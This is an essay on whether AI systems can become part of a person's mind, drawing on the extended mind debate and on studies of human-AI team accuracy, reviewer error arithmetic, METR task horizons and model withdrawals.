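# Reliability, misunderstanding and control when people and AI systems think and decide together

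## What it means for a person and an AI to form one cognitive system

People have always done some of their thinking with things outside their heads, such as fingers, paper, slide rules and other people. In the philosophy of mind, a person and such a resource form a coupled system when each continuously affects what the other does. The extended mind thesis is the stronger claim that a suitably coupled resource is literally part of the person's mind. Its best-known defence, from 1998, used a computer game and a notebook as examples. AI systems that hold conversations, adapt to their users and draft text on request are a harder case.

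Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, asks whether people can build a human-like intelligence while avoiding moral conundrums, unreliability, misunderstandings, and the risk of losing or delegating control to the AI. He draws the question partly from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 compared intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener argued that an owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience.

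Oliveira treats the question as one about coupling, though it is worded as one about building machines. The reason is that an AI that works from its own interpretation of someone's goals poses a different sort of problem once it operates inside that person's thinking. Much therefore depends on what "inside" could mean.

### The Tetris button and the notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins its argument with three people at a screen, each judging whether a shape will fit a socket. The first rotates the shape in her imagination. The second can do the same or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, which is faster. The third lives in a cyberpunk future and has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Using the implant looks like thinking, just as imagining does. But the computer performs the same computation as the implant, and the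 only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Excluding the computer for that reason assumes that thinking happens only inside the skull, which is the claim in dispute.

In the game Tetris, players press a button to rotate falling shapes so that they slot into a growing structure. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that turning a piece 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including 200 to select the button, and about 1,000 in the head. They also found that players often turn a piece to find out whether it fits, before deciding where to put it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, because it changes the world to make the problem easier to think about. By contrast, pouring cement into a hole in a dam is a merely pragmatic action, because the person wants only the physical change.

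Clark and Chalmers draw the parity principle from such cases. If part of the world does a job in a task, and we would not hesitate to call the same process part of the thinking if it went on in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking too. The principle applies whatever machinery does the job. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark adds the example of a Martian born with fast-rotation circuitry in its brain. He says we would readily call the Martian's rotations mental, though the computation is the same one that the Tetris button sets off.

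In Clark and Chalmers's argument, a resource is "reliable" if it is available when the person needs it; whether it gives correct answers is a separate matter. They use this idea to answer the objection that a mind is what a person carries everywhere, and nobody carries a Tetris console everywhere. They grant that the objection is partly right, but they think the real requirement is that the resource be available when needed, as a slide rule is for an engineer who always has it hanging from his belt. Even the brain does not meet this requirement perfectly, since people sleep and get drunk.

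Clark and Chalmers use the most famous example in the literature to argue that beliefs, and not only cognitive processes, can extend outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the address in the notebook does for him what her memory does for Inga.

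Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the address was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Many people's first response is that he believed only that the address was in his notebook, and acquired the belief about 53rd Street when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". One could also say that Inga believed only that her memory held the address and then found out what it was, but nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto uses his notebook as unthinkingly as she uses her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. On their view, Twin Otto has a false belief, and the two men's beliefs differ only because of what is written in their notebooks.

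Not every scrap of paper qualifies, of course. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there, meaning that he accepts it without checking, as people usually accept their own memories.
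- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They call it "arguable" whether belief requires past endorsement, since people can perhaps pick up beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also hold that the fewer of the listed features a case has, the less clearly the word "belief" applies.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark gives three conditions, now known as the trust-and-glue conditions. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, its information must be easy to access, and the person must endorse that information more or less automatically. He no longer requires that the person endorsed it in the past. Clark applies the conditions fairly strictly, accepting the implant and Otto's notebook but rejecting a book in his own home library and mobile access to Google, the last because people do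 not automatically believe what they find there.

The two lists give the same results for notebooks but very different results for AI. If past endorsement is essential, text that a chatbot has just generated is ruled out, because the user cannot have endorsed it before it existed. If past endorsement is optional, whether the text qualifies depends on how far users believe the chatbot without checking. Neither list requires the information to be true, as Twin Otto shows.

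### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind thesis of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it is coupled to one. Their opening example is a pencil that is said to think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The inference is bad, since the neurons that lead into a muscle are coupled to the muscle without being part of it. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, counts this as one of the two main criticisms of the thesis. The other is that its defenders have no "mark of the cognitive", a test for what makes a process thinking.

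Adams and Aizawa propose intrinsic meaning as a necessary mark of thinking. They say that brain states have their meaning without anyone's agreement, whereas words on a page mean what they do by convention. They add that biological memory follows regularities, such as people remembering the start and end of a list best, and that no comparable laws are likely to cover notebooks, photo albums and tattoos together. They accept that extended minds are possible in principle but deny that humans have them.

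Clark replies that not every component of thought needs intrinsic meaning. Someone who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles is plainly thinking, even though the circles are symbols whose meaning is conventional. On the regularities, he argues that processes inside the brain may themselves turn out to be a "motley crew" with little in common mechanically, and that they all count as mental because of how they help to guide reasoning and action. He also clarifies that Otto and the notebook together make up a system that remembers. He doesn't claim that the notebook thinks, since by itself it is no more a cognitive system than a single neuron is.

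That last move greatly weakens the pencil joke. *Cognitive Spread*, by Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams of the objection) and Maher, explains why. The argument starts from the premise that an outer item interacts with the rest of a cognitive system just as an accepted inner part does, and concludes that the outer item is a part too. It does not infer "X is part of Y" from "X is coupled to Y". The paper contrasts the pencil that records "2 + 2 = 4" after the mathematician has worked out the answer with the pencil and paper that someone uses for a long multiplication, where the position of the written digits is part of how she reaches the result.

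Still, Adams and Maher think the objection leaves a real question. A bungee jumper is tightly coupled to his cord, but none of his thinking happens in it, so something beyond coupling must distinguish his case from Otto's. They propose, admitting that this is controversial, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its symbols mean, which involves a kind of self-criticism. This fits a little awkwardly with the requirement that Otto accept his notebook without scrutiny, though they believe Otto meets their condition.

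A different objection bears more directly on Oliveira's worry about control. Keith Butler argued in 1998 that the brain always has the final say over what a person does, so outside resources are not part of the real cognitive system. Clark replies that, by the same test, the mind would shrink to the frontal lobes if they turned out to have the final say. Long-term memory doesn't make decisions, yet nobody excludes it from the mind. The reply works against Butler, but it raises a problem for AI, because it means that a resource can be part of someone's mind without her having any particular control over it.

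Embedded cognition is a more modest rival, and the one that has lasted best. It holds that thinking depends very heavily on outside props but takes place inside the organism. Rupert (2004) defends this view in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*. His example is a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. The man could build a detailed inner picture of everything in the room and search it for a match, but it is far easier to scan for the one thing that moves. His surroundings simplify the problem, and we need to know about them to understand how he solves it, but that does not make the room part of his mind. Rupert compares this to Germany's invasion of Poland, which nobody fully understands without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy was not part of the invasion.

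Wheeler illustrates the difference with a person doing a jigsaw puzzle by picking up pieces and trying them. On the embedded view, the pieces help her think, while on the extended view, they are among the physical things that do the thinking, in the same sense as her neurons.

Rupert's case then rests on conservatism. If the embedded view explains everything that the extended view explains, science should keep the old boundary around the organism and avoid positing many short-lived systems made of people and whatever they happen to be using. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, likewise warns that arguments from parity risk "cognitive bloat". But Clark and Chalmers also appeal to economy. They say that explaining each of Otto's actions through a belief about his notebook is "one step too many". It is hard to see what experiment would settle whether having fewer kinds of system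 matters more than having shorter explanations of what people do.

*Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (2023) calls the result an explanatory stalemate. Some philosophers have tried to break it on other grounds. In *Overcoming Deadlock* (2019), Vold argues that both ethical and scientific reasons favor the extended view. The 2023 paper rejects one of her moral arguments, along with similar ones.

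Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, think that some of the ethical concerns remain whether we treat an AI as part of a person's mind or as a mere tool. If someone secretly reads the notes that Otto keeps online, he has a complaint about privacy whether the intruder has read his mind or only his files. But the choice of view can change who seems to be to blame. They imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies closely on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is a tool that influenced her, attention goes to its developer, but if it is part of her own cognitive system, the biased decisions look like hers.

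Most of the problems Oliveira raises seem to remain whether or not Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind. A wrong address in it sends him to the wrong street either way. How closely he is coupled to the notebook, and whether he checks it, do make a practical difference.

### Extended by an AI, or working alongside one

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) applies these ideas to AI. It defines a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element, coupled to a person, that enables, aids or improves cognition and whose benefit disappears entirely when it is absent. Losing an extender sometimes leaves the person worse off than before they used it, because their own ability has weakened in the meantime. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. A drug that sharpens attention is not a cognitive extender because it acts within the brain, and neither is a rule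 of thumb, because the person internalizes it.

In this notation, A is the person and E is the extender, the AI. A[E] is a single agent, the person as extended by the AI, with new abilities. A+E is a collective, in which the person and the AI contribute to a result as separate parties and the person's way of thinking need not change. In a third arrangement, replacement, E does the job instead of A.

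Someone who feeds a whole novel into a machine translator and accepts the output has outsourced the job. The system instead extends a person who knows a little of both languages and works through the text with it, learning where it fails and correcting sentences that make no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the two together to translate much better than either could alone, though they offer this as an illustration and did not measure it. They also think it crucial that the system lacks autonomy, because if it pursued the task by itself, the arrangement would be a collaboration rather than an extension.

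Their translator corrects the machine, whereas Clark's conditions require the person to accept the information more or less automatically. Their definition requires close interaction and a benefit that vanishes with the device, but it has no condition about belief. So an AI system can be an extender in their sense even while its user checks much of what it produces.

Otto's notebook sits firmly at the A[E] end of the scale. It does nothing unless he writes in it or reads it.

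A navigation app is close to that end as long as the driver uses it turn by turn, watching the road, sometimes ignoring an instruction and getting a new route in return. Adams and Maher recount that the philosopher John Haugeland counted even the road as part of his ability to get from Berkeley to San Jose, and the app interacts with a driver much more than a road does. The driver still does the driving but has given up the choice of route.

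A chatbot that someone uses all day has no fixed place on the scale. A writer who spends the morning arguing with it over a paragraph, taking half a sentence, rewriting it and asking again is in the position of the careful translator. She may spend the afternoon pasting questions into the same chatbot and forwarding the answers unread, in which case she has outsourced those tasks. Clark and Chalmers would not treat the fact that the chatbot talks like another person as decisive evidence for A+E, even in the morning's work, since they allow that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility.

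An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input on each, belongs at the far end. If a person asks an agent to book a trip or rewrite a program and comes back when it has finished, she is not thinking with it in the meantime. At most the two form a collective, A+E, and the agent does the task itself in her place.

Coupling differs from delegation, in which a person gives a machine the authority to make or carry out a decision she could have made herself. In a coupled system she takes part in each step, and the danger is that the AI shapes her thinking without her noticing. Delegation may leave her own thinking untouched, but the machine could misread the task and act before she checks. In practice, coupling can gradually become delegation. A driver who stops looking at road signs, for example, has moved some way toward delegation without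 deciding to.

Even the most closely coupled AI system differs from Otto's notebook in ways that the original argument did not have to address. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect extenders to model their users and adapt their behaviour accordingly. An AI system also produces content that its user never wrote and may never have considered. Partly for this reason, *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that generative AI needs a concept of its own, and it lists an asymmetry of generative power between person and machine among the risks. A company can also change the system. Clowes and colleagues describe a user who spends weeks mastering an app until it works as part of her thinking, then performs worse because the designers have released an update. She could also lose the service altogether, a vulnerability that Clark raised with New Scientist. An AI system that met every condition when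 its user came to rely on it may therefore fail them later through no action of hers. This is why Oliveira proposes a further condition, maintainability, which requires that the person be able to keep re-evaluating the AI and to remove it.

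## Reliability of the access, the answers and the pair

"Reliable" can mean three things when people talk about thinking with a machine. Clark and Chalmers use it to describe access, meaning that the resource is available when needed. People who test AI systems usually mean that the answers are right. A patient whose doctor uses an AI system cares mostly about joint reliability, which is how often the doctor and the AI together reach the right result.

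The access, the answers and the pair can each be reliable without the others. Twin Otto always has his notebook with him, but the address in it, 51st Street, is wrong, so his access is perfect and he still goes to the wrong place. A diagnostic program that is nearly always right is little use to a hospital whose network is down on half of all shifts. A spelling checker that flags every unusual surname is often wrong, but a writer who knows how her friends spell their names can ignore those flags and still use it to catch her typing errors, so the pair does well.

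Good access and good answers also don't guarantee that a person and an AI system will perform well together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors gained little from GPT-4 even though it had a median score of 92% on its own.

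### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose an AI system answers a long series of questions, and a person reviews each answer before anyone acts on it. The AI errs with probability e. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, but she also wrongly overrules a share f of its right answers. Wrong results then come from the errors she lets through and from the right answers she spoils:

joint error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

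Without her, the error rate would be e. Her review therefore helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, that is, if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers in three cases.

| AI's error rate (e) | Share of errors corrected (c) | Share of right answers overruled (f) | Errors left in | Right answers spoiled | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 8.5% |
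| 10% | 40% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 10.5% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 8 | 49 | 5.7% |

In the top row, the reviewer catches most of the AI's mistakes and rarely overrules it wrongly, yet she only lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. If she catches 40% of the mistakes instead, the pair does worse than the AI alone. In the bottom row, she reviews just as well, but the AI has improved. She now nearly triples its error rate, because there are few errors left for her to correct and many more right answers for her to overrule by mistake.

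Rearranging the condition shows that review helps only while e is greater than f/(c + f), which is about 7.7% for this reviewer. To improve on an AI that errs 2% of the time, she would have to overrule no more than about 1.2% of its right answers while still catching 60% of its errors.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but some often do more harm than others. If a pharmacist wrongly questions a correct prescription, the patient may wait an hour, whereas a wrong dose that she misses could kill him. With the figures in the bottom row, review is worth having if an uncorrected error does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer changed to a wrong one. The formula also treats c and f as fixed, though they may well change as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who has seen a thousand good answers may overrule less often but also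 look less carefully.

The formula also covers Otto, who accepts whatever he finds in his notebook, so c and f are both zero and the joint error is e. Clark's condition of automatic endorsement therefore makes the pair exactly as reliable as the resource. Margondai and colleagues think this counts against applying the condition to language models, which often state wrong answers with great confidence. They conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

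That seems right for an AI that errs often, but it doesn't hold in general. With the AI in the bottom row, a user who accepts everything ends up with 2% errors, and the conscientious reviewer with 5.7%. But the user has to know that the AI's error rate is low on the kind of question she is asking, and she can't learn this by accepting everything. Somebody has to check a sample of the answers against the truth.

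### When both make the same mistake

How many of an AI's errors a reviewer catches depends on whether she tends to get the same questions wrong. Suppose a person and an AI each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong when working alone. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of the questions and both are right on 81%. They disagree on the other 18%, so they know to check those again. When they agree, they are wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

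Now suppose that half of each party's errors are on the same questions. Both are then wrong on 5% of questions, and when they agree they are wrong 5.6% of the time. If all their errors coincide, the AI confirms the reviewer's judgment every time, so the check finds no errors and the error rate is still 10%.

A person and an AI often share a source of error, such as a blurred scan, an incomplete file or a mistaken textbook. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which radiologists received an AI's predictions and did no better on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If a doctor and an AI have read the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between the X-ray and a blood test.

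This is a particular problem for close coupling. A writer who has spent all morning working out an argument with a chatbot still has the chatbot's framing in mind when she checks the draft. A colleague who sees only the finished page would probably be a better reviewer because he doesn't start with that framing.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, draw on earlier research holding that pairs gain when the two parties have different information, strengths or patterns of error. They propose measuring the gain by subtracting the better party's solo performance from the pair's performance, then dividing the result by the better party's solo performance. For the doctors with GPT-4, this gives about −17%.

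They also ran a computer simulation. Even when the simulated people lost no skill, no arrangement outperformed the better of the person and the AI working alone until the researchers added a term that let human ability contribute to the assisted result. This is little evidence about real people, since the added term produces the gain. The measure is still useful because it requires a comparison with the AI working alone, which many studies leave out.

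### What experiments on pairs have found

The best-known evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pools the results of many earlier studies. They registered their plan in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, each of which reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The papers were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and covered 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons.

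Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which puts results from different tasks on one scale. On the measures that the experimenters chose, pairs of a person and an AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks:

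| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's error rate is 27% in both rows, so the difference must come from c and f. With the birds, participants corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so they wrongly overruled the AI on at least 5.5% of the reviews it had judged correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, and this fits the arithmetic well.

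Results also varied by the kind of task. For decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). For creation tasks such as writing, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and was not distinguishable from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

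The experiments mostly used simple classifiers, older than the chatbots people use now, and there was some reason to think the result was already fading. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on the supervision of AI systems, reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer evidence doesn't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI only, with almost entirely different studies. They pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and again found that pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two members alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so it would be rash to say that pairs have got worse. But pairs still don't, on average, beat their better member,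 even though AI has become much more capable.

This result calls for some caution because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and dropping eight outliers among them shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent from a different developer agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions it re-examined. The comparison is also demanding, because someone choosing between the person and the AI doesn't know beforehand which will do better.

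Nearly nine in ten of the experiments did not measure the AI alone, so they can show that AI helps people but not whether people improve on the AI's results.

The new analysis also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which the 2024 analysis had too few experiments to establish. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. Its results suggest that pairs improve when people both find out afterwards whether their decisions were right and see explanations of the AI's answers. This fits the formula, because a reviewer who never learns the outcome cannot improve c or f. Both findings are correlations across studies that differ in many other ways, so they still need to be tested directly.

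People don't always perform better with AI than they do alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on software they knew very well. When they were allowed to use AI tools, they took 19% longer but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those early 2025 tools are long out of date, but the mistaken belief is still a warning that people can't judge joint performance by how the work feels.

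### Usually right and dependably right

When an AI agent works through a long task alone, its error rate depends heavily on the task's length. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "time horizon", the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed with a given probability. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, and the AI is usually several times faster. METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

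In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR warns that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The model's 80% horizon was just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. So a person who wants the model to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, has to give it tasks no more than a fifth as long.

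An 80% success rate is still far from dependable. Margondai and colleagues report an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's earlier data fit a simple model in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is therefore (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of h, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

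For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that would be about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. The 14-minute figure is an extrapolation, and it may be too high, because Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon was shorter than five hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again helps only with the mixed third. The user needs to know in advance which tasks the agent always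 fails, or be able to recognize the failure afterwards.

A reviewer helps more here than she did with the accurate AI, because there are more errors to catch. If she again corrects 60% of failures and spoils 5% of successes, she cuts a 50% failure rate to 22.5% and a 20% rate to 12%. But if a project requires all five of its tasks to succeed, and each independently has a 12% chance of failing, the project succeeds only about 53% of the time. These figures also assume that she can check many hours of work as well as she checks a single answer, which is doubtful.

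The horizons are growing quickly. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If that continues, both will keep growing while the ratio between them stays about the same.

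The exact values should be read with some caution. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work, since each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

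Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems can do with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He is a commentator arguing a case, but his comparison concerns work that people actually hand over. Someone who delegates a messy task should probably expect a lower success rate than METR's curve gives for a tidy task of the same length.

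### When the supplier takes the model away

Both the formula and the time horizons assume that the AI is available. For most users, the company that runs the AI decides whether it stays available. In 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model that many people talked with daily. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, cite an estimate that this affected 800,000 users. Many of them protested, and by their own accounts, they had not been confused about what they were talking to. Bye and Kuhlmann object that commentators treated the protests as a symptom of unhealthy dependency and did not ask what the users had lost.

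To put Otto in their place, imagine that the shop that sold him the notebook can take it back overnight. Once it does, he no longer knows where the museum is. On Clark and Chalmers's view, he has lost a belief, just as Inga would if she forgot the address. But Otto could have protected himself by copying the notebook. The copy would serve him equally well, since only the contents matter to him.

A GPT-4o user could not protect herself in this way. She might save every conversation, but she also relied on how the model would respond to her next half-formed idea, and no transcript contains that. Her loss is closer to that of someone in the interdependent couple that Clark and Chalmers allowed for, who still has her partner's letters after the partner has gone. A person who runs a freely downloadable model on her own computer is more like Otto, because she can keep the model for as long as the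 machine works.

The estimate of 800,000 people counts everyone affected, and nobody knows how many of them used the model closely enough to meet the trust-and-glue conditions, so it doesn't show that 800,000 people lost part of their minds. Some may have missed the model's company or style more than any help with thinking. For those who did think with it, Clark and Chalmers's reply that brains are also unavailable during sleep is little comfort, because brains become available again each day.

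A supplier may also withdraw a service because the law has changed. Bye and Kuhlmann report that China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services forbid companies to engineer emotional dependence, and that major platforms responded by removing their companion functions. Millions of users lost access to those functions and also the interactions they had built up, which correspond to the pages of Otto's notebook.

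A company can change a model and keep its name, so users may not notice the change as they would a withdrawal. Such a change can make the pair less accurate even if the new version is more accurate on its own. Suppose a user has learned where an AI tends to go wrong, and the pair has a joint error rate of 8.5%, as in the top row of the first table. An update then lowers the AI's error rate from 10% to 8%, but the remaining errors occur where she doesn't think to look, so she catches 30% of them instead of 60%. The joint error rate rises to 10.2%, but a company that tests only the model will record an improvement.

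## Trusting without checking

Margondai and colleagues hold that a well-used language model is not part of its user's mind, because its answers need checking and Otto does not check his notebook. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A resource is part of a person's mind only if she accepts what it gives her more or less automatically.
2. AI systems make mistakes, and the user cannot tell in advance which answers contain them.
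3. If she cannot tell, safe use requires her to check all the answers.
4. If she checks an answer, she has not accepted it automatically.

So if she uses the AI safely, it is not part of her mind, which is the only conclusion Margondai and colleagues draw. It also follows that if the AI is part of her mind, she is not using it safely. This second conclusion is more worrying in practice, because she can make an AI part of her mind without deciding to, just by no longer checking its output.

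A chatbot's new answers also fail Clark and Chalmers's original condition that the user has endorsed the information in the past, though they could meet it later. If a user checks an address that a chatbot gave her and saves it in her notes, her note is equivalent to Otto's notebook entry. The original condition would therefore count her file of checked answers as part of her mind, but not the chatbot that wrote them. That is fairly sensible, but Clark later dropped the condition, so the argument has to rest on automatic endorsement.

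### Whether people must trust the parts of their own minds

People do not always trust their memories. A man who remembers locking the front door may still go back to check before a long holiday, and nobody concludes that his memory is outside his mind. Clark's phrase "more or less automatically" allows for this, because his argument needs only trust by default, with doubt when something prompts it.

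*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who trusts her navigation app in this way. She always has it on and doesn't question its instructions while everything seems to be going well. She navigates the city very competently with the app and would have almost no navigation skill without it. Presumably she would still refuse to drive into a river. Her case suggests that the fourth premise is too strong, since someone can check a few answers and still trust the rest automatically. But this protects her only if something prompts her to doubt the app when it is wrong.

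Another reply is that AI extenders, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold define them, never required automatic endorsement. Margondai and colleagues think "AI extender" is the better description of language models. The reply works, but it defends the claim that an AI can take part in a person's thinking, rather than the claim that it can hold the person's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers introduced endorsement to explain how a notebook could hold Otto's beliefs, and did not need it for the Tetris player. Similarly, a translator who tests every sentence of a machine's draft may be doing part of her thinking with the machine, even though she does not yet believe anything in the draft. So the dilemma is a serious problem for the claim about beliefs, but much less of one for the claim about thinking.

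### Whether safe use requires checking everything

The third premise doesn't always hold, because a human check can add more errors than it removes. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", in which people override an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are.

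Accepting the output of a narrow and very accurate program may be reasonable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with an AI's help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120 readings (0.2% of all readings), the pathologist adopted the AI's error and was less accurate as a result.

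In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark replies to worries about AI by arguing that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological resources. According to *Extending minds with generative AI*, a podcast episode about the article, he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", a new set of skills for reasoning with AI. The idea is that people can learn to judge what they let into their thinking, much as they learn which friends exaggerate.

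This challenges the second premise. A lawyer may know that her chatbot summarizes contracts well and sometimes invents court cases, even if she can't predict which answers will be wrong. She can accept the summaries and look up every case. Trusting a summary automatically isn't careless, because she checked the chatbot's work earlier, when she was learning what it could do.

This works only if the mistakes fall into kinds that a user can recognize. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that mistakes cluster, though task length did not predict which tasks the agent would fail. The lawyer's habits also go out of date when the supplier changes the model.

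There is little evidence so far on who has such habits. Lu, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, developed a Chinese questionnaire on how people recognize AI's limits, monitor its output and regulate its part in their thinking. People with higher scores also reported knowing more about AI and staying more engaged in their own thinking when they used it. But these are all self-reports, which can be mistaken, as they were for the programmers who wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. A better test would give high and low scorers the same wrong answers and count how many each group caught.

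### Checking a tool that its user no longer notices

Learned habits help only if the user remembers to apply them. Heidegger observed that a skilled carpenter focuses on the nails rather than the hammer. Philosophers call a tool "transparent" when its user stops noticing it while using it, and many designers aim for transparency. Some philosophers have held that a tool must be transparent to be part of someone's mind.

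In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) argues that smart devices pose risks to what we know and believe, and that in some cases these risks should make us reconsider the aim of making tools transparent, so that users don't notice them. A user who does not notice a device is poorly placed to question it. But if a tool must be transparent to be part of the mind, then a device that users keep noticing is merely embedded, meaning that it aids thinking from outside the mind. Wheeler accepts this trade-off and, for risky devices, puts safety ahead of making them part of the mind.

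Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, deny that a tool must be transparent to be part of its user's mind. They also deny that how a tool feels to its user can settle whether it is part of her mind or only affects it. If they are right, an AI could interrupt its user every few minutes and still be part of her mind. Wheeler's practical advice does not depend on whether they are right, because an interruption might make someone check a device, but calling the device embedded will not.

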